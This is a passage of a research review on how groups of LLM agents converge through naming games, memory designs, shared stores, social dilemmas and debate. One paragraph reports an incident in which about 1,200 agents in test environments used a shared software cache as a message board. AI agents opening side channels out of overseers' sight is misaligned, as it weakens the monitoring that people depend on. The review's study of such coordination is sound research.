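The naming game is well known in social science, and papers about it are probably in the models' training data. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, argue that the agents may therefore be reproducing a published result. They showed the game's rules to 14 models, ten times each, and asked what the setup resembled, what to do after a match and how the game would end. Most models recognised a coordination game and answered that a player should repeat a successful choice. Fewer predicted that everyone would converge. Barrie and Törnberg argue that disguising the names would not help, because the models could still recognise the game's structure.

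They also object that the software makes consensus trivial, because it cuts an agent's list down to the matched name after each success. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, defend this rule as a standard part of the game and add that early agreement within pairs can hinder agreement across a group, since different pairs settle on different names. Their own data are stronger evidence against the objection, because Llama 3.1 groups abandoned Q after every agent had matched on it repeatedly, which they could not have done if those matches had removed M as an option.

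According to the reply, the models' answers are evidence against recall because they describe two players rather than a group. When the researchers asked directly, every model they tested said it faced a single opponent. If agents had followed the advice to stay with the first successful name, the group would have remained divided. Memorising the outcome also does not explain why different models favour different names, or why a committed minority can undo a consensus.

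These points convincingly counter the idea that agents steer towards an outcome they remember, but they are weaker against the possibility that agents learned a strategy from their training data, such as repeating a success and copying the partner after a failure. Agents following that strategy could reach consensus without knowing that a group existed, and a minority could still overturn that consensus. Flint Ashery and colleagues accept that agents may have this kind of prior knowledge. They don't consider it a problem, because they define emergence as group-wide coordination arising from local interactions. Much of the remaining disagreement is therefore about what "spontaneous" should mean.

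Testing whether agents are recalling a known result requires a game in which that result is no longer rewarded. Bin Tareaf built such versions of five games, including a naming game that rewards agents for choosing different names. Agents that still converged on one name would be repeating the remembered result even though it lowered their reward, while agents that spread out over the ten names would be responding to the payoffs.

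His most detailed results come from the ultimatum game, in which one player offers a share of 100 points and the other accepts or rejects it. Normally both get nothing after a rejection, but in the altered version the responder received 40 points for rejecting, so it should have refused any offer below 40. Of the 12 models, only the one trained for reasoning did this reliably. Qwen3 32B began rejecting offers of 30 or less but accepted 33 and 37, so its limit was close to the one people usually set in the ordinary game. Recall is a realistic concern in that game, as Flint Ashery and colleagues agree, but the naming game has no correct name for a model to remember.

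Even a naming game with reversed payoffs could not show where a successful strategy came from. Finding that out would require training two models that differ only in whether their training data includes texts about coordination games, then comparing how groups of each model behave.

In Bin Tareaf's naming game, every agent saw the ten names in the same order, so copies of one model could agree quickly by picking the same name without learning anything from each other. When he shuffled the list separately for each agent, seven of eight models still reached consensus in every run but took 1.5 to 2.6 times as long. The eighth, Qwen2.5 7B, reached consensus in only two of three runs. Agreement was still faster than in the classical game, which he attributes to the copies' shared preference for certain names. Flint Ashery and colleagues had shuffled their lists from the start, so the order of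 the names cannot explain their results.

### Group size

Running thousands of agents takes a lot of computation, but each agent's choice of name in this game depends only on its memory. With two names and a memory of five rounds, there are 1,365 possible memories, counting shorter ones from early in the game. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025) recorded a model's choice probabilities for each memory and ran simulations from the stored values. In the one case checked against live model output, only 4 of 64 memories gave significantly different probabilities, about as many as chance would produce.

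The study tested GPT-4o, Phi-4, QwQ-32B and Llama 3.1 70B with 11 pairs of words such as "her" and "his". In groups of 24, interaction could strengthen a single agent's preference, reverse it, or create one where there had been none. Single agents of all four models had nearly the same starting preference between "her" and "his", but QwQ and Phi-4 groups tended to settle on "her", while GPT-4o and Llama groups tended to settle on "his".

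Larger groups settled on the favoured word more often, and once groups were large enough, every simulated group that reached consensus chose it. The size needed ranged from two agents, for Llama choosing between "short" and "tall", to about 10,000, for QwQ choosing between "Black" and "White". The favoured word could also change with group size. A single Llama agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more favoured "gay".

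In a small group, a few chance matches can put either word in most agents' memories. In a large group, such accidents largely cancel out, and the small asymmetries in how agents respond to their memories decide the result. For very large groups, Flint and colleagues describe the process with an equation that leaves chance out:

dx_k/dt = −x_k + Σ_i Σ_j x_i x_j P_k(i, j)

Here x_k is the share of agents with memory k, and P_k(i, j) is the probability that an agent with memory i moves to memory k after meeting one with memory j. The first term represents agents leaving memory k, and the sum represents those arriving. Full agreement on a word is stable if the group returns to it after a small disturbance.

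For GPT-4o and Phi-4, agreement on either word in a pair was stable for all 11 pairs. A large group that starts with empty memories will settle on the favoured word, but one that already uses the other word can stay with it. Predicting the outcome in a large group therefore requires knowing its starting point.

The threshold is also less sharp than it sounds. Flint and colleagues typically ran 1,000 simulations for each case, so they would usually have missed a result that occurred once in 10,000 runs. Where both words are stable, the less favoured one probably becomes steadily rarer as the group grows, without becoming impossible at any exact size.

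Larger groups do not always agree. Large groups of Llama agents often failed to settle on one word when choosing between "old" and "young" or between "less" and "more". Other research cited by De Nobili and colleagues found a maximum group size for consensus, which varied by model. Agents in that research could see the whole group's behaviour, whereas agents in the naming game know only their own recent encounters. *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (2026) restricts encounters further, placing 16 agents on fixed networks where each plays only with its three neighbours.

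### Structure in invented languages

In the naming game, agents settle on one of several fixed names, but in experiments with invented languages they can alter the words as they use them. In *Shaping Shared Languages*, Kouwenhoven, Peeperkorn and colleagues (2025) gave pairs of Llama 3 70B agents, pairs of people and mixed pairs a set of made-up words such as "pikuku". Each word stood for a picture, and the pictures differed in shape, colour and number of items. The words were random at first, so the names for two pictures of blue shapes were no more alike than any other two names.

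After learning 15 words, the partners took turns naming a picture for the other to identify. Whenever an agent produced a new word for a picture, that word replaced the old one in its vocabulary. An earlier study by the same group, with agents only, had found that the languages became more structured, with similar pictures getting similar words, and that communication became more successful. In the later study, human, agent and mixed pairs all developed vocabularies that worked. The agents' languages had less variety than the human ones and more often used one word for several pictures. Mixed pairs produced languages closer to the human ones.

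The agents could not have remembered these words from training, but the regularity may come as much from how a single model infers missing words as from the exchange between two agents. When an agent had to name a picture during the game, the software removed that picture's entry from the vocabulary in the agent's prompt. The agent had to infer a word from the remaining entries, which favours reusing parts of words for similar pictures even before a partner responds.

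## What agents remember and how it changes coordination

Kouwenhoven and colleagues made an agent invent a word by removing one entry from its prompt. They could do this because a language model retains nothing between calls, so anything an agent remembers is text that software puts back into its context. The software's developer decides how much text goes back, who writes it and which other agents can read it.

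### Five forms of agent memory

| Form | What reaches the model at its next turn | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Full transcript | Every earlier message, word for word | Nothing, until the text outgrows the context |
| Sliding window | The last few exchanges, word for word | Everything older, however useful |
| Summary | A shorter account that a model has written and may rewrite | Exact wording, and any detail the writer left out |
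| Private notes | Whatever the agent chose to write down | Anything it did not note |
| Shared store | Entries by any agent, once this agent looks them up | Anything nobody wrote down, and often who wrote the rest |

Designers often combine these forms, for example by adding a page of notes to a window of recent messages. Wang and colleagues' tangram players could see the full transcript, while the agents in Flint Ashery and colleagues' naming game could see only the last three or five rounds.

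Each new summary usually starts from the last one, so omissions and mistakes carry over. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) names repeated summarising as the main cause of drift in stored memory, and proposes measuring the drift against an unedited log of what the agent observed. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) tested seven published memory systems with GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Sonnet 5, and each fell from its best performance in at least one setting. When agents managed their own memory files, all four models tested did better at first than with no memory, then got worse, and DeepSeek V4 Pro ended below its starting point. Padding the prompt to about 790,000 tokens changed accuracy by less than 4 points, so the length of the text was not the cause. These agents worked alone, but two partners whose summaries drifted separately would also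 lose track of what they had agreed.

Human memory for conversation differs from all five forms. People tend to keep the gist and gradually lose the wording, whereas a context window drops an exchange all at once. People who cannot recall a partner's label often recognise it when they hear it again. An agent keeps no such trace of a label that has left its context, unless later text repeats it. *The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes human memory as sparse and compressed, and suggests that forgetting helps people to forgive. An agent with a transcript still has the full text of every past quarrel in its context.

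### Inventing a code

The philosopher David Lewis described the signalling game in 1969. A sender knows something that a receiver needs to know, but can only send signals that have no meaning yet. In *From Signals to Structure*, Talebirad, Redman and colleagues (2026) had pairs of GPT-5.4 mini agents play this game for 200 rounds.

The eight objects covered every combination of red or blue, circle or square, and small or large. In each round, both agents saw the same four objects, but only the sender knew which was the target. It sent a short string such as "ABA", the receiver guessed, and both then learned the right answer. Random guessing would succeed 25% of the time. The agents had to invent the code themselves, but the researchers gave the sender a strategy, which was to reuse codes that worked and to give different objects different codes.

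All agents could see the last 20 rounds, and four of the five memory designs gave them something more. The table gives average accuracy over three runs with 27 possible messages.

| Added to the window | Rounds 1–50 | Rounds 151–200 |
|---|---|---|
| Shared board | 72% | 83% |
| Nothing | 40% | 66% |
| Private notebook of up to 150 words, rewritten each round | 55% | 65% |
| Private list of ten slots, one edit per round | 39% | 53% |
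| The same list and a general note | 50% | 46% |

The shared board did best, but a program maintained it, counting which messages had worked for which objects and showing both agents the same table. Outdated and contradictory entries piled up in the slot lists. The general note was meant to hold insights about the code, but by round 30 it had turned into reminders already in the agents' instructions.

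The notebook reached 77% in rounds 101–150 and then fell back. The senders' notebooks show that they reused old codes for new objects, which made what the receiver had learned wrong and may explain the drop. Neither agent could read the other's notebook, so a receiver could discover the change only by failing. *Forgetting Our Way to Shared Meaning* (Liu, Tsang and Kelly, 2026) draws a related distinction between actual and perceived convergence, and finds that memory was critical to both in simulations of simple artificial agents.

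Agents can reach 66% accuracy even with an ambiguous code. Without added memory, an average of 75% of objects shared their usual message with another object. The receiver could often still pick the right object because it had only four to choose from. If every message stood for two objects, the wrong one would be among the other three candidates in 3/7 of rounds. A receiver that guessed between the two in those rounds and was right in the rest would score 79%.

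Agents built a more reliable code with 25 possible messages, each two letters long, than with eight. With 25 messages, pairs with notebooks reached 87% and pairs without them 75%, averaged over three runs. With eight messages, one per object, both designs averaged 54% over eight runs. Most of the eight-message runs either went well or got stuck early. Once two objects had the same message, only one unused message could separate them, and both agents had to start using it for the same object.

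In repeated runs by Talebirad and colleagues, increasing the number of messages from 8 to 25 raised accuracy by 33 points for pairs with notebooks, while adding notebooks at 25 messages raised it by 12. These results do not support their conclusion that memory design matters more than message count.

The notebook may matter most when there are many possible messages. With 64 possible messages, agents with only a window scored between 34% and 52%, whether the window covered 5 rounds or 40, while agents with a notebook and a ten-round window scored 94%. These figures come from single runs, and three runs with the usual 20-round window gave a smaller gap, 76% with the notebook and 58% without. A longer window probably failed to help because the sender kept trying new messages. If it had kept to eight, the agents would have had no more to remember than before, and 20 rounds usually include nearly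 all the objects. A written list gives the sender a reason to keep using the codes it has.

Partners could succeed even when they stored the code in different forms. In one run, the sender's notebook gave each letter a meaning, such as A for red and D for circle, while the receiver listed only whole messages and the objects they stood for. The pair reached 88%.

### Long memory in different networks

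Unlike a receiver in the signalling game, which remembers one partner, an agent in a network has a memory that mixes several partners who may be using different names. *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, by Aliakbar Mehdizadeh and Martin Hilbert, reports 432 naming games with agents built on Gemini 2.0 Flash, a model from early 2025. Each game had 16 agents, ten letters to choose from and 1,600 pairings, or about 200 per agent. The agents remembered their last 2, 5 or 10 pairings.

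The researchers call four of their eight networks decentralised. In these, a few steps connect any two agents and there is little clustering. The four they call centralised have tighter clusters or longer paths between agents.

| Network | Memory | Pairings before settling | Successful pairings at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decentralised | 2 | 419 | 99.6% |
| Decentralised | 10 | 615 | 85.2% |
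| Centralised | 2 | 926 | 94.2% |
| Centralised | 10 | 190 | 89.1% |

A group counted as settled once the number of names in use stayed close to its final level, even if that was three or four names. Longer memory made decentralised groups settle more slowly and centralised groups much faster, but it left more names in use in both. In centralised networks, longer memory therefore sped up agreement within neighbourhoods but not across the whole group.

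The agents' choices closely followed a rule called fictitious play, in which a player expects partners to do what it remembers them doing most often. Two invented cases show why this rule has opposite effects on speed. In the first, an agent in a decentralised network remembers only the name P, and all its neighbours have just switched to Q. If its memory holds two pairings, it forgets P after two new ones. If its memory holds ten, P is still in the majority after four new pairings, so the agent keeps using an outdated name.

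In the second case, two of an agent's three neighbours belong to its own cluster and use P, while the third belongs to another cluster and uses Q. The agent is paired with this third neighbour a third of the time. With a memory of two, Q makes up at least half of what the agent remembers 56% of the time, so the agent often has reason to consider switching. With a memory of ten, this happens only 21% of the time. The agent stays with P, its cluster settles on P, and the neighbouring cluster can settle on Q in the same way.

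Results for individual agents support this explanation. Agents that linked separate parts of a network succeeded less often than others in the same network, and the gap was larger with a memory of ten than with a memory of two. Agents in dense neighbourhoods succeeded more often, and longer memory increased their advantage.

The main uncertainty is how far the result extends beyond these eight small networks. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert gave 240 of the recorded histories to Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o mini, which chose the same letter as Gemini about 95% and 94% of the time, so the rule is unlikely to be peculiar to Gemini. But the researchers did not rerun the games with these models, and occasional differences could build up over a game.

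### Coordination through a shared store

In both kinds of game, the agents knew they had a partner. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that did not know this. Each run had four copies of one model. Two had short sums to do alone, and the other two each had half of a problem.

In one run, the first agent of this pair had to add up the digits of 861298, which gives 34, and multiply the result by a number called C_A, whose value its prompt did not give. The second had to find C_A by adding up the digits of 659838, which gives 39, and multiply it by the first agent's sum, C_B. Neither could work out the answer, 1,326, alone. All four agents shared a store where they could save intermediate work. Each prompt described the store, but none mentioned other agents.

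The two agents, both copies of GPT-6 Astra, listed the store's contents and found it empty. Each saved its own number under the name in its task and listed the contents again. Each then saw the missing name, read the value and submitted 1,326.

A second researcher at the same university then rebuilt the experiment from a written description, without access to the original software. Both members of the pair got the right answer in 48 of 50 of the original GPT-6 Astra runs and in all 50 of the new ones. Models differed sharply in whether either member of the pair wrote anything to the store:

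- GPT-6 Astra, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 nano did so in every valid run of both versions.
- Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 9 of 50 original runs and 16 of 50 new ones.
- Gemini 3.7 Flash did so in none of 100 original runs, but in 10 of 49 new ones.

Models differed much less in how readily they read entries. Across both versions, an agent listed the store and saw an entry that another agent had written in 501 runs, and in 493 of those some agent read such an entry. In a later test, the researchers put both halves into the store beforehand, and Gemini 3.7 Flash pairs succeeded in all 100 runs, so they could use a partner's number when the store contained one.

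Timing also affected whether agents read each other's entries. They usually checked the store at their first step, when it was empty, and wrote to it at their second, so an agent had to look again to find a partner's number. The original prompt told agents to "check your workspace again before submitting". Without this instruction, the number of runs in which a GPT-6 Astra agent read another's entry fell from 50 of 50 to 1 of 50 in both versions of the experiment. The agents also wrote to the store less often.

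To check that the agents were coordinating through the shared store, Abrahamsson and colleagues gave each agent a private store and left the prompt unchanged. Success for GPT-6 Astra pairs fell from 49 and 47 of 50 runs to none. This is the firmest result in the study, because only the sharing changed and the effect appeared in both versions. The success rates depend on details of the setup. When the second researcher reworded the tasks and prompts, GPT-6 Astra pairs succeeded in only 13 of 50 runs. GPT-5.4 lost 49 of 50 runs in the new version because its replies broke the required format.

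Agents can do this without intending to cooperate. One may save a number for its own later use, and another may look up C_A because its task mentions C_A. Some reads were accidental. For example, two agents with unrelated sums both saved their answers as "eighth_term". One read back the other's 77, noticed it was wrong, and submitted its own 52. With the reworded prompts, most of what counted as coordination between GPT-5 nano agents came from such name clashes, and no pair got the right answer.

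Abrahamsson and colleagues argue that agents were not writing for an audience, since they wrote just as often when the store was private. This is weak evidence, because the agents could not tell whether their store was private, so an agent hoping for a reader would have written in either case. The agents' written reasoning is more informative. Of 381 agents in the original runs that had half of a problem and read another agent's entry, only 21 mentioned another worker or process, and none of the 100 GPT-6 Astra agents did. Written reasoning can leave things out, so this does not rule out intent, but a simple search for a missing variable explains the agents' behaviour.

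An incident in July 2026 prompted the study. According to the evaluation organisation METR, about 1,200 agents in OpenAI test environments turned a shared software cache into a message board. Those agents wrote to one another, whereas the agents in the experiment left numbers under variable names.

### Memory of past defections

In the games described so far, agents lost nothing by helping each other. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Liu, Li and colleagues had agents play this and three similar games for up to 500 rounds with the same partners. They used seven open models released between 2023 and 2025, and varied the number of past rounds agents could see from 0 to 80. The table shows how often agents cooperated in some of these combinations.

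| Model and game | 0 rounds | 2 rounds | 10 rounds | 80 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, prisoner's dilemma | 47% | 92% | 23% | 21% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, public goods game | 0% | 75% | 23% | 4% |
| Gemma 3 12B, trust game | 1% | 51% | 32% | 10% |
| Mistral 7B, trust game | 15% | 38% | 39% | 35% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, prisoner's dilemma | 36% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A short history usually helped because it let agents return a partner's cooperation, but a long one often reduced cooperation. The paper reports this "memory curse" in 18 of 28 combinations of model and game, but that count includes every combination in which cooperation did not stay at 95% or above, even Mistral's small decline in the trust game.

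The proposed explanation is that one defection provokes another, and agents with a long history continue to see both for many rounds. To separate the effect of the history's content from that of its length, Liu, Li and colleagues took agents that could see 80 rounds of the trust game and replaced the oldest 78 with invented rounds of mutual cooperation. Cooperation largely recovered in all five models tested, so length alone did not cause the decline. The test cannot show whether the agents became more trusting or just continued the most common move in their context.

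Agents also tended to cooperate more when they gave only a decision, without writing out their reasoning first. In the game where the difference was largest, Llama 3.3 with 80 rounds of history cooperated 100% of the time without written reasoning and 7% of the time with it. Part of the gap may come from the history itself, since agents that never defect have no defections to remember.

In another test, Liu, Li and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on reasoning about long-term benefits, taken from the public goods game. Its cooperation rate with 80 rounds of history rose to at least 96% in all four games. But 98% of the training examples ended in cooperation, so the model may have learned mainly to cooperate rather than to look ahead. The researchers acknowledge that they could not fully separate the two effects.

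*How memory can affect collective and cooperative behaviors* (Hishiki, Arita and Suzuki, 2026) reports that remembering even one past encounter could sharply reduce cooperation. The study placed 100 Gemini 2.0 Flash agents with randomly assigned personality scores on a plane, where they could move around and play the prisoner's dilemma with nearby agents. They remembered up to three encounters with each opponent. Average cooperation fell from 90% with no memory to 26% with one encounter, 14% with two and 8% with three. Agents with no memory gathered into large cooperative clusters, while those that remembered three encounters scattered and defected.

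Personality had a large influence on this drop. Without personality in the prompt, cooperation fell less, from 96% to 51%. Agents with low agreeableness scores cooperated less, so they probably gave the others more defections to remember.

Agents with no memory mostly defected in *The Memory Curse* and cooperated on the plane, but "no memory" meant different things in the two studies. In *The Memory Curse*, these agents knew nothing about what their partner had done, so one remembered round gave them their only evidence that a partner could be trusted. Agents on the plane could already see whether each neighbour was currently cooperating, and could move away if it was not, so memory mainly added a record of past defections. The models and payoffs also differed, which could account for some of the contrast.

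Hishiki and colleagues also scored the tone of sentences about the past in the agents' reasoning and found that it became more negative as memory grew. The decline was already visible in the first 30 steps, which they take as evidence that the model itself interprets long histories negatively. The early decline doesn't establish this, because half the agents started as defectors and the groups could have diverged within 30 steps. A fairer test would show agents the same history at different lengths.

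### Why longer memory has opposite effects

Much of the conflict between these findings disappears once the content of memory is separated from its length. Repeating a partner's last move produces agreement in a naming game and repeated defection in a prisoner's dilemma. In both games, an agent's response enters its partner's memory and makes the same response more likely next time. Both agents gain from matching on any name, but matching each other's defections keeps them defecting.

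Labels and defections also differ in how long they are worth remembering. A label remains useful for as long as the partner uses it, so an agent needs to keep it even if it has not come up for 50 rounds. It becomes a hindrance only when others have switched to another label, as in the decentralised networks. An old defection, by contrast, may have been an accident or a response to an earlier one, and it becomes less useful over time for predicting what the partner will do now. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert cite an experiment with human players in which cooperation was highest when players could remember the last two rounds.

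Results almost never go out of date. For example, the digits of 861298 always add up to 34, regardless of who added them or what they intended. A stored result can still be missing, wrong or misleadingly named, so an agent gains more from knowing who wrote it and for which task than from seeing more of the surrounding conversation.

A team working on a real task would have all three kinds of memory in the same transcript. Cutting that transcript to the last two rounds might stop a conflict, but it would also delete the team's vocabulary and finished work. A designer could keep labels in a list that agents rarely change, store results with their author and purpose, and delete records of conflict after a few rounds. Liu, Li and colleagues suggest selective forgetting as a next step, and Talebirad and colleagues suggest telling senders to treat established codes as fixed. Neither group has tested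 its suggestion, and none of these experiments varied the three kinds of memory separately within one task.

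## Convergence in reasoning, judgement and role

Agents that work together can become alike in more than the names they use and the moves they make. Suppose two household robots are looking for a toy. Both may say it is in the kitchen (the answer), and both may say so because one of them saw it there (the reasons). They may also have the same idea of where everything else in the house is (the picture of the situation). And both may end up giving instructions when one was supposed to follow them (the role). Any of these can converge without the others, so each needs its own measure.

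| What converges | What researchers compare | What can look like influence but isn't |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | How often agents choose the same option, before and after discussion | Agents would have chosen the same option alone |
| Reasons | The wording and meaning of explanations, or how far an answer moves when a peer's reasoning is added | An agent chooses first and writes its reasons afterwards |
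| Picture of the situation | The overlap between what each agent has seen or heard about | Both agents explored the same rooms |
| Role | Whether a message belongs to the agent's role or its partner's | An agent falls back on habits from its training |

### Labels in 7,500 group discussions

Social scientists often analyse text by giving each passage a short label, or code, that sums up its theme. In inductive coding, they invent the labels as they read. Parfenova, Denzler and Pfeffer (2025), in *Emergent Convergence in Multi-Agent LLM Annotation*, had groups of two, three or five agents do this for 500 online comments that human raters had disagreed about. Groups of each size discussed each comment five times, for one to five rounds, which gave 7,500 discussions and over 125,000 utterances.

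The agents ran on different open models: Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-R1 70B, Gemma and Mistral. Each agent first proposed a label alone. In every round, the agents took turns revising their labels after reading one-sentence summaries of the earlier turns. At the end, each agent wrote a final label.

The wording of the labels usually became more similar. With a prompt that defined what a code is, five-agent groups averaged a ROUGE-L score (the overlap measure that Ko and Geiping used) of 0.62 after one round and 0.72 after four. With a prompt that asked for a social scientist's perspective, the scores were only 0.28 and 0.32. Scores for two-agent groups were erratic. With the first prompt, they were 0.77 after one round and 0.51 after two.

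Parfenova and colleagues also measured code stability, which is how much of its own label an agent keeps from one round to the next. They define it in two ways, as the share of labels that stay identical and as the share of words that stay the same. An agent that changes one word in four would score 0 on the first definition and 75% on the second. Four of the five models were stable throughout, while DeepSeek varied more. All five used more assertive language over time, judging by the number of words such as "clearly" minus the number of words such as "might".

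To estimate influence, the researchers compared each agent's label with every other agent's label from the previous round. By this measure, Gemma and DeepSeek had the most influence in early rounds and Llama 3.3 in later ones, while DeepSeek was increasingly influenced by the others. But a match does not show that one agent influenced another. In one discussion, Maverick and DeepSeek both proposed "Challenging Sexist Stereotypes" before either had read anything from the other. The study had no control in which agents revised their labels alone, so it cannot show how much of the similarity came from discussion.

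The researchers' evidence for convergence in meaning is a fall in the labels' intrinsic dimension. Like Ko and Geiping, they turned each label into an embedding, a list of numbers that marks a point in a space of meanings. The points may fill only part of that space, and their intrinsic dimension is how many numbers are needed to locate a point within that part. Beads on a bent wire, for example, have an intrinsic dimension of 1 because the distance along the wire is enough to locate each bead.

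The estimate uses the distance from each point to its nearest neighbour, r₁, and its second-nearest, r₂. For points of dimension d, the probability that the ratio of these distances exceeds x is

P(r₂/r₁ > x) = x^(−d)

When there are many dimensions, volume grows quickly with distance, so a point's second-nearest neighbour is usually only slightly further away than its nearest. Five-agent groups started at a dimension of 7.66, which implies a median ratio of the second distance to the first of about 1.09. They ended at 0.42, which implies a ratio of about 5.2. The dimension fell from 7.94 to 0.64 in three-agent groups, but only from 13.55 to 13.11 in two-agent groups.

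Parfenova and colleagues interpret the fall as a compression of meaning, but near-copies could explain much of it. They pooled all the agents' labels, so if agents settle on almost the same label for a comment, many points gain an extremely close neighbour and the ratios can become very large. This would explain estimates below 1, the value expected for points along a line. Even before any discussion, the estimate was much lower with three labels per comment than with two. When the researchers calculated it separately for each model, with one label per comment, it stayed mostly flat in three-agent groups. Agents seem to have agreed more about each comment without clearly narrowing the range of themes across comments. Near-copies are not a complete explanation, though, because two-agent groups also wrote similar labels and their estimate hardly changed.

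Labels could still lose detail as agents reached agreement within a discussion. For one comment, the first labels included "Criticizing Enabling Culture", "Compassionate Condemnation" and "Misguided Compassion", but all five agents ended with "Exasperated Urban Compassion Fatigue & Policy Critique". The comments had no correct label, so whether this was an improvement is a matter of judgement. *SCALE* (2025) reports that discussion between agents raised agreement by 41.1% and accuracy by 15.4% across seven coding tasks from social science that did have correct labels.

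### Evidence and majority pressure in debate

In multi-agent debate, agents answer a question alone, read each other's answers and reasoning, answer again and then vote. An agent that changes its answer may have found its own mistake, accepted an argument or followed the majority.

Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, separated these causes by giving 4,900 multiple-choice questions to five copies of GPT-4o. On 1,040 questions where the copies disagreed, each copy started from its first answer and answered again under three conditions: reconsidering alone, seeing its peers' answers without reasoning, and seeing their answers with reasoning. The table sorts changed answers by the least information that produced the change.

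| When the answer changed | Total | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Wrong to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On reconsidering alone | 1,923 | 727 | 452 | 744 |
| To a peer's answer, on seeing bare answers | 960 | 349 | 295 | 316 |
| To a peer's answer, only on seeing reasoning | 487 | 146 | 166 | 175 |

The agents gave 5,200 first answers to these questions and changed 37% of them with no peer involved, so a raw count of changed answers greatly overstates peer influence. Of the 3,277 answers the agents kept when reconsidering alone, 29% switched to a peer's answer when the agent saw only peers' answers. That figure is probably still too high, because an agent that kept its answer once might have changed it on a second try. On another set of questions, identical calls to GPT-4o gave different answers 22% of the time.

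The last row is the closest to persuasion by argument, and slightly more of its changes went from right to wrong than from wrong to right. In a further test, Hao and colleagues showed agents a wrong answer from one invented peer, on questions where GPT-4o had seemed easy to mislead. GPT-4o adopted the answer 64% of the time when it was given alone, 78% when the peer added text that looked like reasoning but solved nothing, and 87% when the peer added a plausible false argument. The empty text also raised adoption in Qwen3-Plus, from 23% to 36%, but a bare claim that the answer was correct raised it just as much. In DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the empty text lowered adoption from 20% to 12%. A plausible false argument swayed all three models more than empty text did, so agents can be persuaded by an argument without being given good evidence.

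Agents with four peers were right 6% of the time when no peer had the correct answer, 14% with one, 61% with two and 89% with three. The jump from one correct peer to two, where the wrong answer loses its majority, suggests that agents were largely counting votes.

On the disputed questions, individual accuracy rose from 36.9% to 42.2% when agents reconsidered alone and to 45.9% when they read their peers' reasoning. Over all 4,900 questions, the accuracy of the majority vote rose from 76.22% to 77.35% after discussion, but it reached the same 77.35% when agents reconsidered alone. Compared with reconsidering alone, debate corrected 107 majority answers and made another 107 wrong.

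*Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) found much the same with three copies each of Qwen3.5-9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 4 E4B. Debate improved on the first vote by 1.2 points for Qwen and Gemma, and by 0.5 points for Llama, though the Llama gain is uncertain. But after debating, all three copies agreed on a wrong answer 3.1 to 7.4 points more often than after reconsidering alone.

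Their study also tested when the agents settled on an answer. The researchers made agents answer immediately after reading their peers' messages, before writing any reasoning. Among the Qwen copies that later changed their answer in debate, 65% already gave the new answer at this point, compared with 22% of those that changed while reconsidering alone. The difference was similar for Gemma and smaller for Llama. Much of the reasoning that agents write after reading their peers may therefore justify a choice they have already made, and similar explanations are weak evidence that agents reached an answer in the same way.

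Peers' reasoning influenced agents that read it. In Qwen, reasoning without a stated answer moved the agent's preference about twice as far as a bare answer did. In all three models, a stated track record moved preferences more than a title such as "professor" did.

Some studies report that debate lowers accuracy. In *SLMJury* (2026), a Qwen3-4B model judging answers was right 87.81% of the time alone and 87.04% after debate. When its copies disagreed at the start, wrong arguments swayed the correct copy in 35% to 40% of cases. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), teams of ten copies of a 7- or 8-billion-parameter model did no better by debating than by self-correcting in isolation, and debate used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025) found that agents in a correct majority almost always finished with the right answer, while a wrong majority kept weaker models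 from correcting themselves.

An agent can also adopt the group's answer without any deeper change. *Silent Dissent* (2026) found that agents that had yielded to a unanimous majority still represented the premise behind their original answer in their internal activations. *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (2026) describes a similar gap between the answers agents give in public and in private. Asking each agent again in private would be a simple way to check whether the agents really agree after a debate.

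### Agreement without influence

Following a majority is sensible if its members tend to make different mistakes, but copies of one model tend to make the same ones. They have the same weights and usually nearly the same prompt, so each copy has nearly the same probability of giving a particular answer to a question. Suppose a model gives a particular wrong answer 70% of the time. Three copies that never communicate will all give that answer in 34% of trials, and at least two will give it in 78%. A fourth copy that reads their answers learns little from the majority beyond its own tendency to give the same wrong answer.

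In the first round of Hao and colleagues' study, five copies of GPT-4o gave the same answer to 79% of the questions before seeing one another's answers. The published accuracy figures imply that roughly one in seven of these unanimous answers was wrong. Debate could not correct these errors, because the researchers held it only on questions where the copies disagreed.

Different models share mistakes too. When two models both get a four-option question wrong, they would pick the same wrong option a third of the time by chance. In a collection of 71 models cited by *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), they did so 60% of the time. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more strongly correlated between models with the same developer or base architecture, and between more accurate models.

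Giving copies of a model different personas does not reliably stop them from failing on the same questions. *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) measured the correlation between the errors of an advocate, a sceptic and a domain expert on six sets of questions, where 1 would mean that two personas always fail together. The correlation between the advocate and the expert ranged from 0.67 to 0.93. The sceptic was more independent on some sets. Its correlation with the advocate was 0.29 on one set, but 0.98 on another.

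Batra and colleagues turn such correlations into a number of effective independent voters. If ρ is the correlation between three agents' correctness,

n_eff = 3 / (1 + 2ρ)

For three agents, this gives 3 when ρ is 0, 1.5 when ρ is 0.5, and 1 when the agents are always right or wrong together. On questions where the agents initially disagreed, three agents were equivalent to 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters after twelve rounds of debate, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 after twelve rounds of reconsidering their answers alone.

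Agreement almost guarantees a low score after debate, because unanimous agents are all right or all wrong. A group that had combined its members' knowledge perfectly would also score 1. The score is worrying here because accuracy rose only slightly, which suggests that the agents gave up most of their independence for little extra knowledge. Debate studies therefore need a control in which agents reconsider their answers alone, much as studies of shared wording need pseudo-dyads.

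### Shared pictures of a task

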